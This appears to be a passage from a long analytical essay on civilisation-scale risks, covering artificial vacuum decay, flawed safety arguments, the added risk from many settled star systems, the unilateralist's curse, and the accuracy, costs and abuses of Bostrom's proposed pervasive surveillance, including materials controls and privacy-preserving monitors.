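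Such a machine would need only about 160 million joules in total, roughly what an electric car's battery holds, but concentrating that energy would be difficult. Each electron would need about 5 × 10^10 GeV, several million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful collider today. Conventional accelerators achieve at best about 100 million volts per metre. At that rate, an electron would have to travel 500 million kilometres to gain enough energy, more than three times the distance to the Sun. Experimental plasma accelerators produce fields up to about a thousand times stronger, but only over short distances. Even if engineers could maintain such fields along the whole machine, it would have to be longer than the distance to the Moon.

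The second method uses collisions between muons, heavier relatives of the electron, to make a thousand Higgs bosons that fly towards the same point. At the necessary energies, each boson would travel less than a thousandth of a millimetre before decaying. Quantum mechanics also limits how tightly the beams can be packed, so the method would require far more than a thousand colliders. Strumia concludes that the laws of physics provide a large safety factor even if the vacuum is unstable.

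A civilisation might also try to start a decay with a very small, hot black hole. Strumia thinks the chance would again be exponentially small, but he acknowledges that other physicists disagree.

Someone might have a peaceful reason to try, because in one of Strumia's examples, converting the vacuum would release about 10^37 times as much energy per unit volume as nuclear fuel. He discusses whether people could open a bubble, hold it back with intense beams, and extract energy from it. A failed attempt would be the kind of accident Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability.

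### When the safety argument is wrong

Physicists can put extremely low numbers on these dangers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the chance that black holes made at the LHC would cause a disaster below 10^−40. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure is the chance of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is correct. Let X be the disaster, and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

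P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it does. The total is

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6,

or about a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had given 10^−40 instead of 10^−9, the answer would still be one in a million.

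A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also note that an influential argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of containing an error. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for observer selection.

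The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is much harder to estimate. Jaffe and colleagues stress that finding a flaw in the evidence from the Moon does not make dangerous strangelets any more likely, because all four unlikely conditions would still have to hold. Someone who accepts this could set P(X|not A) far below one in a thousand, and the total risk would fall in proportion. Ord and colleagues reply that a very low figure needs its own argument. For example, if society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%.

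A flaw in one safety argument can be less dangerous when other independent arguments support the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC's black-hole study for using three. First, tiny black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. Third, if they also lost their charge, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

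Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Because there is no plausible way for the pencil to do so, they say, *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel. Untested high-energy experiments are different, because physicists can describe a way in which they might cause a disaster.

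The people who built nuclear weapons relied on calculations of this kind, and one of their most famous was correct. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the calculations in a 1946 report, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints its summary. The scientists found that the heated air would always lose more energy through radiation than the reactions produced. Where they were uncertain, for instance about how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, they assumed the worst. Even so, they recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

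Eight years later, scientists from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6.) Only about 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, the type they expected to react. The rest was lithium-7, and they had neglected a reaction in it that supplied much of the energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, and a member of a Japanese fishing crew died.

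The Bravo prediction was a best estimate, while the 1946 report was meant to show that a fire in the atmosphere was impossible even on pessimistic assumptions. An error of a factor of 2.5 would not matter to a safety argument with a margin of many orders of magnitude, but pessimistic assumptions about known reactions give no protection against a reaction that nobody has included. A similar omission could undermine an argument about vacuum decay, since all the calculations extrapolate a theory far beyond the energies at which anyone has tested it.

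### Why no defence would work

Vacuum decay is the limiting case of offence dominance because, once a bubble is growing freely, no amount of spending could protect anyone from it. Only the people who created the bubble could use Strumia's idea of holding it back with beams. In his example, they would have less than 10^−24 seconds before the bubble grew to about 10^−16 metres across and became much harder to control. After that, holding it back would soon take more energy than the bubble had released.

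Nobody would receive a useful warning either. Light and radio signals travel only slightly faster than the bubble's wall, so a message from a destroyed star system would arrive at almost the same moment as the bubble, too late for anyone to retaliate.

Distance protects people against most weapons, but vacuum decay could destroy a civilisation however many star systems it had settled, which makes it a galaxy-scale risk. The only safe distance is currently about 16 billion light years, beyond which the expansion of the universe carries galaxies away too fast for light leaving here now ever to reach them. Settlements that spread that far apart would eventually be safe from one another, but until then a single disaster could destroy them all.

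To cause vacuum decay by any method physicists can now describe, however, an attacker would need a machine larger than the Earth. Few actors could build one, it would be hard to hide, and others might have years to stop the attempt. A mature civilisation might find a much smaller design, or discover that the vacuum is stable and no design would work. If a small design did exist, people would be safe only if they stopped every attempt before anyone switched on the machine.

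## How small risks add up across many actors and star systems

Settling other stars could enormously increase the number of groups able to cause a catastrophe, and so the number of attempts people would have to stop. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone argues that a civilisation spread across the galaxy would contain a vast number of societies too far apart to control one another. If each had even a tiny chance of starting a disaster that destroys them all, he argues, one of them eventually would. Stone credits the name in the title of his sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), to a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog.

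### Settlement as protection and as danger

People usually expect space settlement to make humanity safer. Gottlieb (2023) explains in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that settlements on different worlds, like well-separated refuges on one planet, are unlikely all to suffer the same catastrophe. For example, an asteroid that hit the Earth would spare Mars.

Gottlieb allows for exceptions, including vacuum decay. In a comment on Stone's essay, Toby Ord points out that extra settlements increase the risk of such a disaster because they give it more places to start. A galaxy with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Ord thinks getting the risk down to 1% per century might not be very hard. But for the whole galaxy to reach 1%, each system would need to reach one in ten trillion, and he is less sure that this is possible.

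Ord combines both effects in a simple model. In each century, the people on each planet have a 10% chance of destroying themselves and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone everywhere. As long as one planet's population survives, it can resettle the others.

| Planets | Chance of losing all of them to separate local disasters | Chance that one planet destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
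|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | practically nil | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | practically nil | 63% | 63% |

In Ord's example, a civilisation is safest on six planets. Beyond about 105,000 planets, it is in more danger than if it had stayed on one. Ord chose the risk levels arbitrarily, but the safest number stays small even if they are very different. If each planet's chance of destroying everyone were one in a trillion, the safest number would still be only 12.

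### What could destroy a galaxy

Most disasters cannot spread across a galaxy. Stone sets aside nuclear war and asteroids, which threaten a single planet, and exploding stars, which threaten only nearby systems. He lists ten dangers to a whole galaxy, some as speculative as time travel. The table gives his guesses for three of the more concrete ones, and its last column multiplies those guesses together.

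| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |

These are Stone's own guesses, and he invites others to correct them. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one was a real threat would be about 90%. In the sequel he is less confident, and puts the chance that any such dangers are real at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day".

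The list is probably incomplete. Stone compares himself to an ancient Roman trying to predict how AI could bring down a modern civilisation, and assumes that he has named fewer than half of the dangers. To look for a trend, he sorted 100 threats from space by decade of discovery. The rate of discovery may have peaked, which would suggest that fewer remain to be found, but he notes that AI could speed up discovery again.

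### How the risks combine

Let p be the chance that one star system starts a galaxy-wide catastrophe in one century. If N systems act independently for T centuries, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

With p = 10^−12 and N = 10^11, the risk is about 10% per century, so the civilisation would last only about a thousand years on average. A billion years is ten million centuries, so NT is 10^18. For an even chance of surviving that long, p would have to be below about 7 × 10^−19.

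The formula assumes that the systems are independent and that p is constant and above zero. Stone's conclusion could be wrong if any of these assumptions is false.

The distance between stars makes it plausible that systems would act independently. Gottlieb, drawing on a study of past empires such as Rome's and Britain's, suggests that a government could reach about six light months from its centre, while the nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away. But societies can behave alike without a common government. If every system ran the same AI software in the same circumstances, either all of them would start the catastrophe or none would. With p at 10^−12, the risk to the galaxy would then also be 10^−12 per century, instead of the 10% it would be if systems acted independently.

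Real systems would fall between these extremes, because even identical machines develop different faults and operate in different conditions. A shared design would also bring back some of the danger that settlement was meant to remove, since one computer virus might cripple every system. Another commenter on Stone's essay worries about how much freedom and diversity people would lose by making their societies so similar.

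N counts only independent actors who are able to start the disaster, not all settlements. Ord suggests that some settlements would not add to N, such as robotic outposts that harvest energy, communities with simple technology, and virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside. He also doubts that a larger population within one system raises the risk in the same way, because a well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizens. A galaxy could therefore have many people but a small N, though keeping N small for billions of years would probably require enforcement.

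Shared values could lower p itself. Civilisations would only have to agree never to risk everyone's destruction. In the sequel, Stone suggests they might do so by discovering the same moral truths or by relying on similar AI systems, and he considers this possibility one of the strongest reasons to doubt the hypothesis. But agreement could make things worse. He thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galaxy would be to end suffering on an enormous scale, and civilisations that agreed about morality might all come to see such destruction as a duty.

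A civilisation might also become safer as it learns. If the number of systems stays the same, the galaxy's total risk over all time can stay small, as in Ord's example of a risk that drops by a tenth every century. But while the civilisation is still expanding, the risk from each system, p, has to fall faster. If settlers spread in all directions at a steady speed, the number of systems grows with the cube of time, and the total risk stays finite only if p falls faster than the inverse fourth power of time. Each time the settlers' total travel time grew tenfold, p would have to fall by a factor of more than 10,000.

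### If the catastrophe is impossible

If physics does not allow anyone to start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, p is exactly zero, and no number of actors would change that. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, invited 105 researchers to answer questions about one such catastrophe, and 20 replied. On average, they put the chance that the present vacuum is metastable at 45.6%. They then assumed that it is, and estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay. Eleven answered 0%, while five answered 90% or more. (The paper gives the mean as 18.8%, but the individual answers it describes imply a mean of at least 25%.)

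Four of those who answered 0% argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, it would have happened already. This argument is weak for arrangements of particles that, by Strumia's calculation, have never occurred naturally. Respondents at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone finds this convincing, which is why his own guess for vacuum decay is as high as 50%. The researcher Lukas Finnveden disagrees. He points out that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay that reviews the possible methods, puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately cause vacuum decay at around 25%.

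The chance that a disaster is possible at all does not grow with the number of star systems. If there is a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay, the chance that someone eventually does is at most 25%, however many systems there are. When Stone says that catastrophe is effectively certain, he is assuming that at least one of these disasters is possible.

Another commenter, Michael St Jules, adds that a civilisation should grow more confident of its safety the longer it survives, like someone who keeps tossing a coin and never sees tails. Suppose people start with a 25% credence that their galaxy runs a 10% risk per century, and a 75% credence that it runs none. After 50 centuries without a disaster, the first credence should fall to about 0.2%, if they are entitled to count their own survival as evidence. But a long record of survival is only weak evidence against much smaller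 risks. A risk of one in a million per century would probably cause no disaster in 50 centuries, yet it would make catastrophe practically certain over a billion years.

### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

Even if everyone wanted what was best for the galaxy, more actors would mean a greater chance of a disastrous mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which any member can act alone and will do so if the action seems likely to do good. The most optimistic member therefore decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did so, expecting little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

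In their model, each agent's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of one. If the true value is −1, the action is harmful, but each agent has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. With N agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which has the same form as the formula for star systems. This chance is about 50% for four agents and 97% for 20. For 100 billion agents, it stays above 50% unless the harm is at least about 6.8 times the typical error.

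The agents could avoid the curse by pooling their information or holding a vote, but both would be slow between stars. They could also demand stronger evidence before acting, which requires no communication. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, agents in a pair should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54, and agents in a group of four only if they estimate it to be above 1.

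Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who defied the majority have often done good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A society can accept some harmful leaks in return for valuable ones, but it cannot make the same trade when a single mistake would destroy it.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the unilateralist's curse affects agents who follow only their own impressions. An agent's choice makes a difference only if everyone else holds back. If the others hold back because their evidence looks bad, the agent should doubt its own evidence. But if everyone reasons this way and always holds back, their restraint no longer reveals anything about their evidence. The post's solution is therefore for agents with favourable evidence to act only some of the time.

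With 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each agent with a favourable impression acts on it about 15% of the time. A harmful action then goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every agent followed its own impression. Adding more agents hardly changes the 43%. That risk would still be far too high with a galaxy at stake. However, the example treats a harmful action as no worse than a missed opportunity. If the agents wanted to be more than 75% sure before acting, none of them would act.

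Careful and well-meaning civilisations would therefore be unlikely to run an experiment they all knew might destroy the galaxy. The curse is more worrying when the danger is hard to recognise, because a single civilisation that overlooked it could cause the catastrophe.

### Escaping or resisting the disaster

In reply to Stone, the commenter Jelle Donders suggested that some settlers would escape any disaster if probes flew apart at nearly the speed of light, because the distance between them would grow at almost twice that speed. Another commenter, Dan Keys, pointed out that relative speeds do not add up this way. Two probes that leave in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light move at about 94% of it relative to each other, so a bubble of decayed vacuum could still catch them.

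*Destroying the universe* models such a race between settlers and bubbles. If the settlers travel fast enough and the bubbles start late enough, people at the frontier survive even if most of the galaxies behind them are destroyed. If the bubbles are fast enough to overtake the frontier, almost nobody survives. As a rough guide, a bubble that starts a million years after the settlers leave will catch them within 14 billion years unless they average more than about 99.99% of the speed of light, including stops.

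Donders notes that in 100 to 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have isolated the Milky Way and its neighbouring galaxies from everything else. After that, a disaster elsewhere in the universe could not reach them, though one that started among them still could.

A settled star system might not need to flee from weapons and machines. Finnveden argues that to destroy something very distant, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, which can dodge. An attacker ten light years away sees a space habitat where it was ten years ago, and a laser beam would take another ten years to arrive. In those 20 years, a habitat accelerating at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity could move farther than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Planets cannot dodge this way, and a guided weapon could follow its target. But defenders could surround their system with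 debris, which would wreck any object arriving at close to the speed of light.

Finnveden thinks attack is less likely than not to have the advantage in such wars. Stone originally argued that offence always wins at the limits of technology. In the sequel, he expects physics to favour defence but still worries that someone could release self-replicating machines in an uninhabited region, where they could multiply before attacking. If defence always succeeded against machines, his list would be much less alarming. Combining his figure for strange matter with the 25% estimate for vacuum decay gives about a 37% chance that at least one of them is a real threat.

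A commenter named Sharmake goes further, arguing that once a civilisation has surrounded even one star with solar collectors, almost nothing could destroy it unless present physics is badly wrong. On this view, settling other stars would carry a small risk of ruin but would probably not doom anyone. Stone replies that someone could dismiss each danger on his list separately, but that one or two are probably real. His list is weaker evidence than this suggests, because several entries depend on similar speculation about undiscovered physics and could all be wrong together. Vacuum decay is a partial exception to Sharmake's claim, because the Standard Model of particle physics already suggests that the vacuum may be metastable, though it remains doubtful whether anyone could make it decay.

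### What the silent sky shows

If advanced civilisations tended to destroy galaxies, astronomers might be able to see the results. Joseph Chu, another commenter on Stone's essay, argues that alien civilisations have had about nine billion years to develop, and that one could have settled the Milky Way in roughly 100 million years. Yet nobody has seen any sign of them, and no disaster they caused has destroyed the Earth. Chu concludes that humanity may be alone in the galaxy, that the dangers may be exaggerated, or that benevolent aliens may be preventing such disasters, which he considers the most likely explanation.

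Stone replies that if aliens had already started such a disaster nearby, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical neighbourhood of the universe every 10,000 years, any observers would still find that their own planet had survived. Philosophers such as Teruji Thomas, who deny that survival biases the record, could still treat the Earth's long history as evidence of safety.

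The sky provides better evidence about disasters that spread more slowly than light. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that a chain reaction of this kind would appear as a growing dark sphere, which people could see before it reached them. Astronomers know of no such spheres. But faster disasters would give less warning. One that spread at 99% of the speed of light would be visible for only the last 1% of its journey. Machines that killed civilisations but left the stars shining might not produce a dark sphere.

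Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's late formation to put an upper limit on the rate of vacuum decay, but this gives only a loose limit on decay that aliens might cause. Their calculation assumes a constant rate since the Big Bang, whereas aliens could not have triggered decay until they had evolved and developed the technology. The Earth's late formation is even weaker evidence about the risk from hostile machines, which, as Kent remarks, would probably target planets that already existed.

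The sky would also be silent if no other civilisation had ever existed. In that case, nobody has yet had a chance to destroy a galaxy, and the silence is no evidence of how likely a civilisation is to do so. If others do exist and the hypothesis is true, humanity could not make itself safe by staying in the Solar System, because a disaster started by another civilisation would destroy humanity too.

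## Pervasive surveillance as protection, and its costs

If no defence works once an attack has begun, people can stay safe only by stopping every attack beforehand. Bostrom turns to surveillance for this reason. He thinks secrecy, controls on ingredients and threats of punishment would not be enough against Type-1 vulnerabilities such as easy nukes. The only general solution he finds is preventive policing, in which the state watches everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an attack.

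Whether police could do this depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activities. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ran chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and injured thousands of people. An organisation like that has to recruit members, buy equipment and occupy buildings, so attentive police would have plenty to notice. Someone who could prepare an attack in a kitchen in one afternoon would leave very little evidence, and police would have only a few hours to find it.

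Surveillance does less against Bostrom's other types of vulnerability. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape. The danger of a nuclear first strike comes from governments themselves. Bostrom adds that better social control may have made wars worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

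### The High-tech Panopticon

To show how far surveillance might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI systems work out what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or armed police.

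People may take off their tags only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs to see them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Encryption would not protect plotters, because the cameras would see whatever they typed or read.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers what else such a system could do. He also mentions less drastic versions. In one, only people on a list of suspects wear tags. In another, the system removes identities from each suspicious recording and sends it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities see the recording only if at least ten of those citizens think it deserves investigation.

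### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom argues that if a sufficiently easy method of mass destruction exists, civilisation will need something like universal surveillance to have a general ability to survive it. He leaves open whether any such method exists. People often misread his claim as unconditional. The technology news site Futurism, for example, reported that he thinks mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to stop humanity from destroying itself with its own technology.

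He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He hardly discusses the drawbacks, but warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor. Still, a hurried reader could easily misread the paper, because its opening summary of policy implications includes the need for "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and the condition attached is easy to miss.

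The conditional claim also assumes that there is no adequate protective technology. Good enough vaccines and air filters would make it unnecessary to watch everyone who might release a pathogen. Surveillance would therefore be needed only for as long as the vulnerability lasts. The argument also supports using it only to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, and not to enforce ordinary laws.

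### The cost in money

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person per year. He thinks the price might fall to that level, but he does not derive it from the cost of the parts. The percentage is higher if world output is measured at market exchange rates rather than at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

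| Year | Population | Total cost at $140 each | Share of output at market exchange rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | $1.08 trillion | about 1.2% | about 0.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | $1.16 trillion | just under 1% | a little over 0.5% |

When Bostrom published the figure, it was correct only if output was measured at purchasing-power parity. It is now correct by both measures, though partly because inflation has raised the dollar value of output while the price in the table is still $140.

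The cost would be about 0.16% of output in a country that produces $90,000 per person, but 14% in one that produces $1,000. Since a single unwatched country could be enough for an attacker, rich countries would probably have to pay for surveillance in poor ones.

Even so, the world could afford pervasive surveillance. Nielsen notes that the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, or more than $900 per American. Bostrom thinks a surveillance system that worked as intended might save money, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

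### False alarms and missed plotters

Accuracy is a much greater obstacle than money. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotters, and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. It would flag about eight million innocent people, so even if it caught every plotter, only about one in a thousand of the people it flagged would be guilty.

Bostrom imagines that after an easily made bomb had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, 800,000 innocent people would be in prison, and keeping the number that low would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If plotters were rarer, the false-alarm rate would have to be even lower to maintain the same ratio.

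| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter, with 8,000 plotters | With 8 plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

With only eight plotters in the world, a ratio of a hundred to one would require a false-alarm rate of one in ten million.

These figures also assume that the system judges each person once, whereas the Panopticon would judge everyone continuously. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of people each day, an innocent person would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

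How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If an officer could dismiss each alarm by watching a recording for ten minutes, eight million alarms a day would keep about 170,000 officers busy, a manageable number for the whole world. If 100 citizens watched each recording, as in Bostrom's alternative, every person on Earth would have to watch one about every ten days.

A second check, by officers, could also greatly reduce wrongful arrests. If officers wrongly confirmed 0.1% of the eight million false alarms, 8,000 innocent people would be arrested, or one for each plotter. But this assumes that whatever fooled the software would not also fool the officers. A second check also gives plotters another chance to escape. If the software and the officers each recognise 99% of the plotters they examine, about 160 of the 8,000 plotters would escape.

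For a weapon that needs only one attacker, even 160 is far too many. A system that caught 99.9% of plotters would still miss about eight, and would have about a one in 3,000 chance of catching all 8,000. If every missed plotter succeeded, keeping the risk of catastrophe below 1% would require a system that missed no more than about one in 800,000. New plotters would also keep appearing. At a 1% risk per generation, the chance of catastrophe would reach 63% after a hundred generations, or roughly 3,000 years.

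A system can catch more plotters by treating weaker evidence as suspicious, but it then flags more innocent people. Suppose it gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of plotters and of innocent people form two bell curves of equal width. To miss only one plotter in 800,000 while flagging only 0.01% of innocent people, the two averages would have to be about 8.4 standard deviations apart. The average heights of men and women differ by roughly two. If the gap were four standard deviations, a system that missed so few plotters would flag about three-quarters of innocent people.

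A test for a physical object might separate would-be attackers from other people more sharply than any test of character or opinions, since almost nobody has an innocent reason to keep a smallpox culture at home. Surveillance is therefore most promising where an attack requires something rare and distinctive. It is least promising where the ingredients are ordinary and the police have to guess at intentions, but ordinary ingredients also make an attack easy for the largest number of people.

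### Tyranny, conformity and standby systems

Bostrom names several ways surveillance could do harm even if it worked. It could protect a despot from rebellion. It could let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who now escape notice by being anonymous. And people who believe that everything they say is recorded might become cautious and conventional. A lasting global tyranny with these powers would itself be an existential catastrophe.

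There is already evidence that democracies, as well as dictatorships, abuse surveillance. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament committee's report on many cases of democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) draws on research by Steven Feldstein, who found governments using AI surveillance in every major region of the world. He writes that even democracies with strong legal traditions and oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

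Individual officials also misuse surveillance systems. Garfinkel (2018), in *The Future of Surveillance*, says that employees of America's National Security Agency (NSA) looked up their partners and former partners often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt". The Panopticon's officers could do far more damage. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a randomly chosen staff of 170,000 has about a 15% chance of including at least one such person, who would know how to avoid detection.

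These cases show that legal limits on surveillance often fail, but we cannot infer from them how likely a well-designed system is to end in tyranny. In his earlier notes on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nielsen is surprised that the NSA and companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done so little harm to individuals they know so much about. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple cannot imprison him, and a system that could stop a mass murderer would need people with the power to imprison others.

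Conformity is harder to observe than spyware, because nobody records the remarks people decide not to make. Pervasive surveillance could also weaken the safeguards against its own abuse. Officials who abuse their powers are often exposed by colleagues who talk secretly to journalists or investigators, and nobody could have those conversations in secret while wearing a freedom tag.

Bostrom doubts that a government would have enough time if it tried to avoid these harms by waiting until a dangerous technology appears. A reliable worldwide system would take many years to build, whereas a blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon only days after the result is published. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby.

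A standby system would be less useful than one in constant operation. It would have no record of what people had bought or built before the government switched it on. Its operators would also know little about its error rates, having never run it at full scale. Yet it would still pose much of the political danger. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines a government installing cameras in every home and using them only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for many years, a later government that ignored it could use the same cameras. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism".

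He also gives a reason why building such a system early might make tyranny less likely. If people are going to build one eventually, a careful design from a calm period may be safer than one that frightened officials put together in a crisis. This argument depends on the assumption that somebody will build it anyway, but there are signs that they might. Nielsen thinks the world is already sliding into surveillance in response to one crisis after another, with police forces and other powerful bodies often designing the systems.

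Some members of the public have a similar impression. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) reports the discussions of a citizens' panel on a technology that detects vibrations along fibre-optic cables. Some members feared that it would give the state more surveillance powers and be much harder to control once in place. Others thought it would add little to existing surveillance, and several seemed to regard further growth as inevitable. These views don't show what governments will do, but such resignation would make it easier to introduce a Panopticon gradually.

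### Controlling materials instead of people

The most successful protection against home-made nuclear weapons is control of plutonium and enriched uranium, which does not require watching everyone. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it, and Nielsen reports that his remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. Neither could have built a bomb without one of these materials. A small number of governments control the materials fairly well, and guarding a few hundred sites is much easier than monitoring everyone who understands physics.

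Biology offers similar opportunities. Bostrom suggests that governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, which would check each order for dangerous sequences, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. He also recommends licences for amateur genetic engineering, checks on suppliers' customers, and background checks for staff in certain laboratories. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) also think that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks with few drawbacks.

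Checking a smaller group of people also produces fewer false alarms. If 100,000 people ordered synthetic DNA, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag only 100 of them, and a company could ask each one for an explanation before filling the order.

These measures have gaps. Bostrom points out that existing biosecurity rules differ between countries, so an attacker can look for the most lenient country. The rules also focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although the main danger increasingly comes from information and equipment. An attacker might split an order among several companies, or design a pathogen that doesn't resemble any listed one. And if an attack required only ordinary materials, controlling rare ones would not prevent it.

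In that case, knowledge might be the only remaining bottleneck. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) discusses "dominant recipes for ruin", which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies people had. He says that if there were a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. He finds this example implausible and worries more about self-copying machines. Suppressing a branch of science would mean watching what scientists read and discuss, one of the most intrusive kinds of surveillance.

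### Monitors that report only danger

Where a government does have to monitor people, it could learn much less about them than it would with the Panopticon. Garfinkel gives the example of a police officer checking a bag for a bomb. Opening the bag reveals everything in it, whereas a perfectly accurate sniffer dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

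Software can sometimes do the same for data. Suppose one person has robbed three banks, and police want to know whose phone was near each bank at the time. Traditionally, they would collect tens of thousands of records from phone masts near the banks and look for a name that appears in all three sets. With secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique, the phone companies' computers can find the match without showing the police any other names. Garfinkel also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agency prove that it is following an approved procedure without publishing details that would help criminals get round it.

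AI systems could also do the monitoring. Barnett and Scher suggest wiping the monitors' memories, so that an AI system could watch something private, report any sign of danger, and forget the rest. Nielsen mentions similar ideas for screening DNA orders, using encryption that lets a computer check data without decoding it. This could protect customers' commercial secrets. It might also keep the list of dangerous sequences private, since a published list could show attackers what to make.

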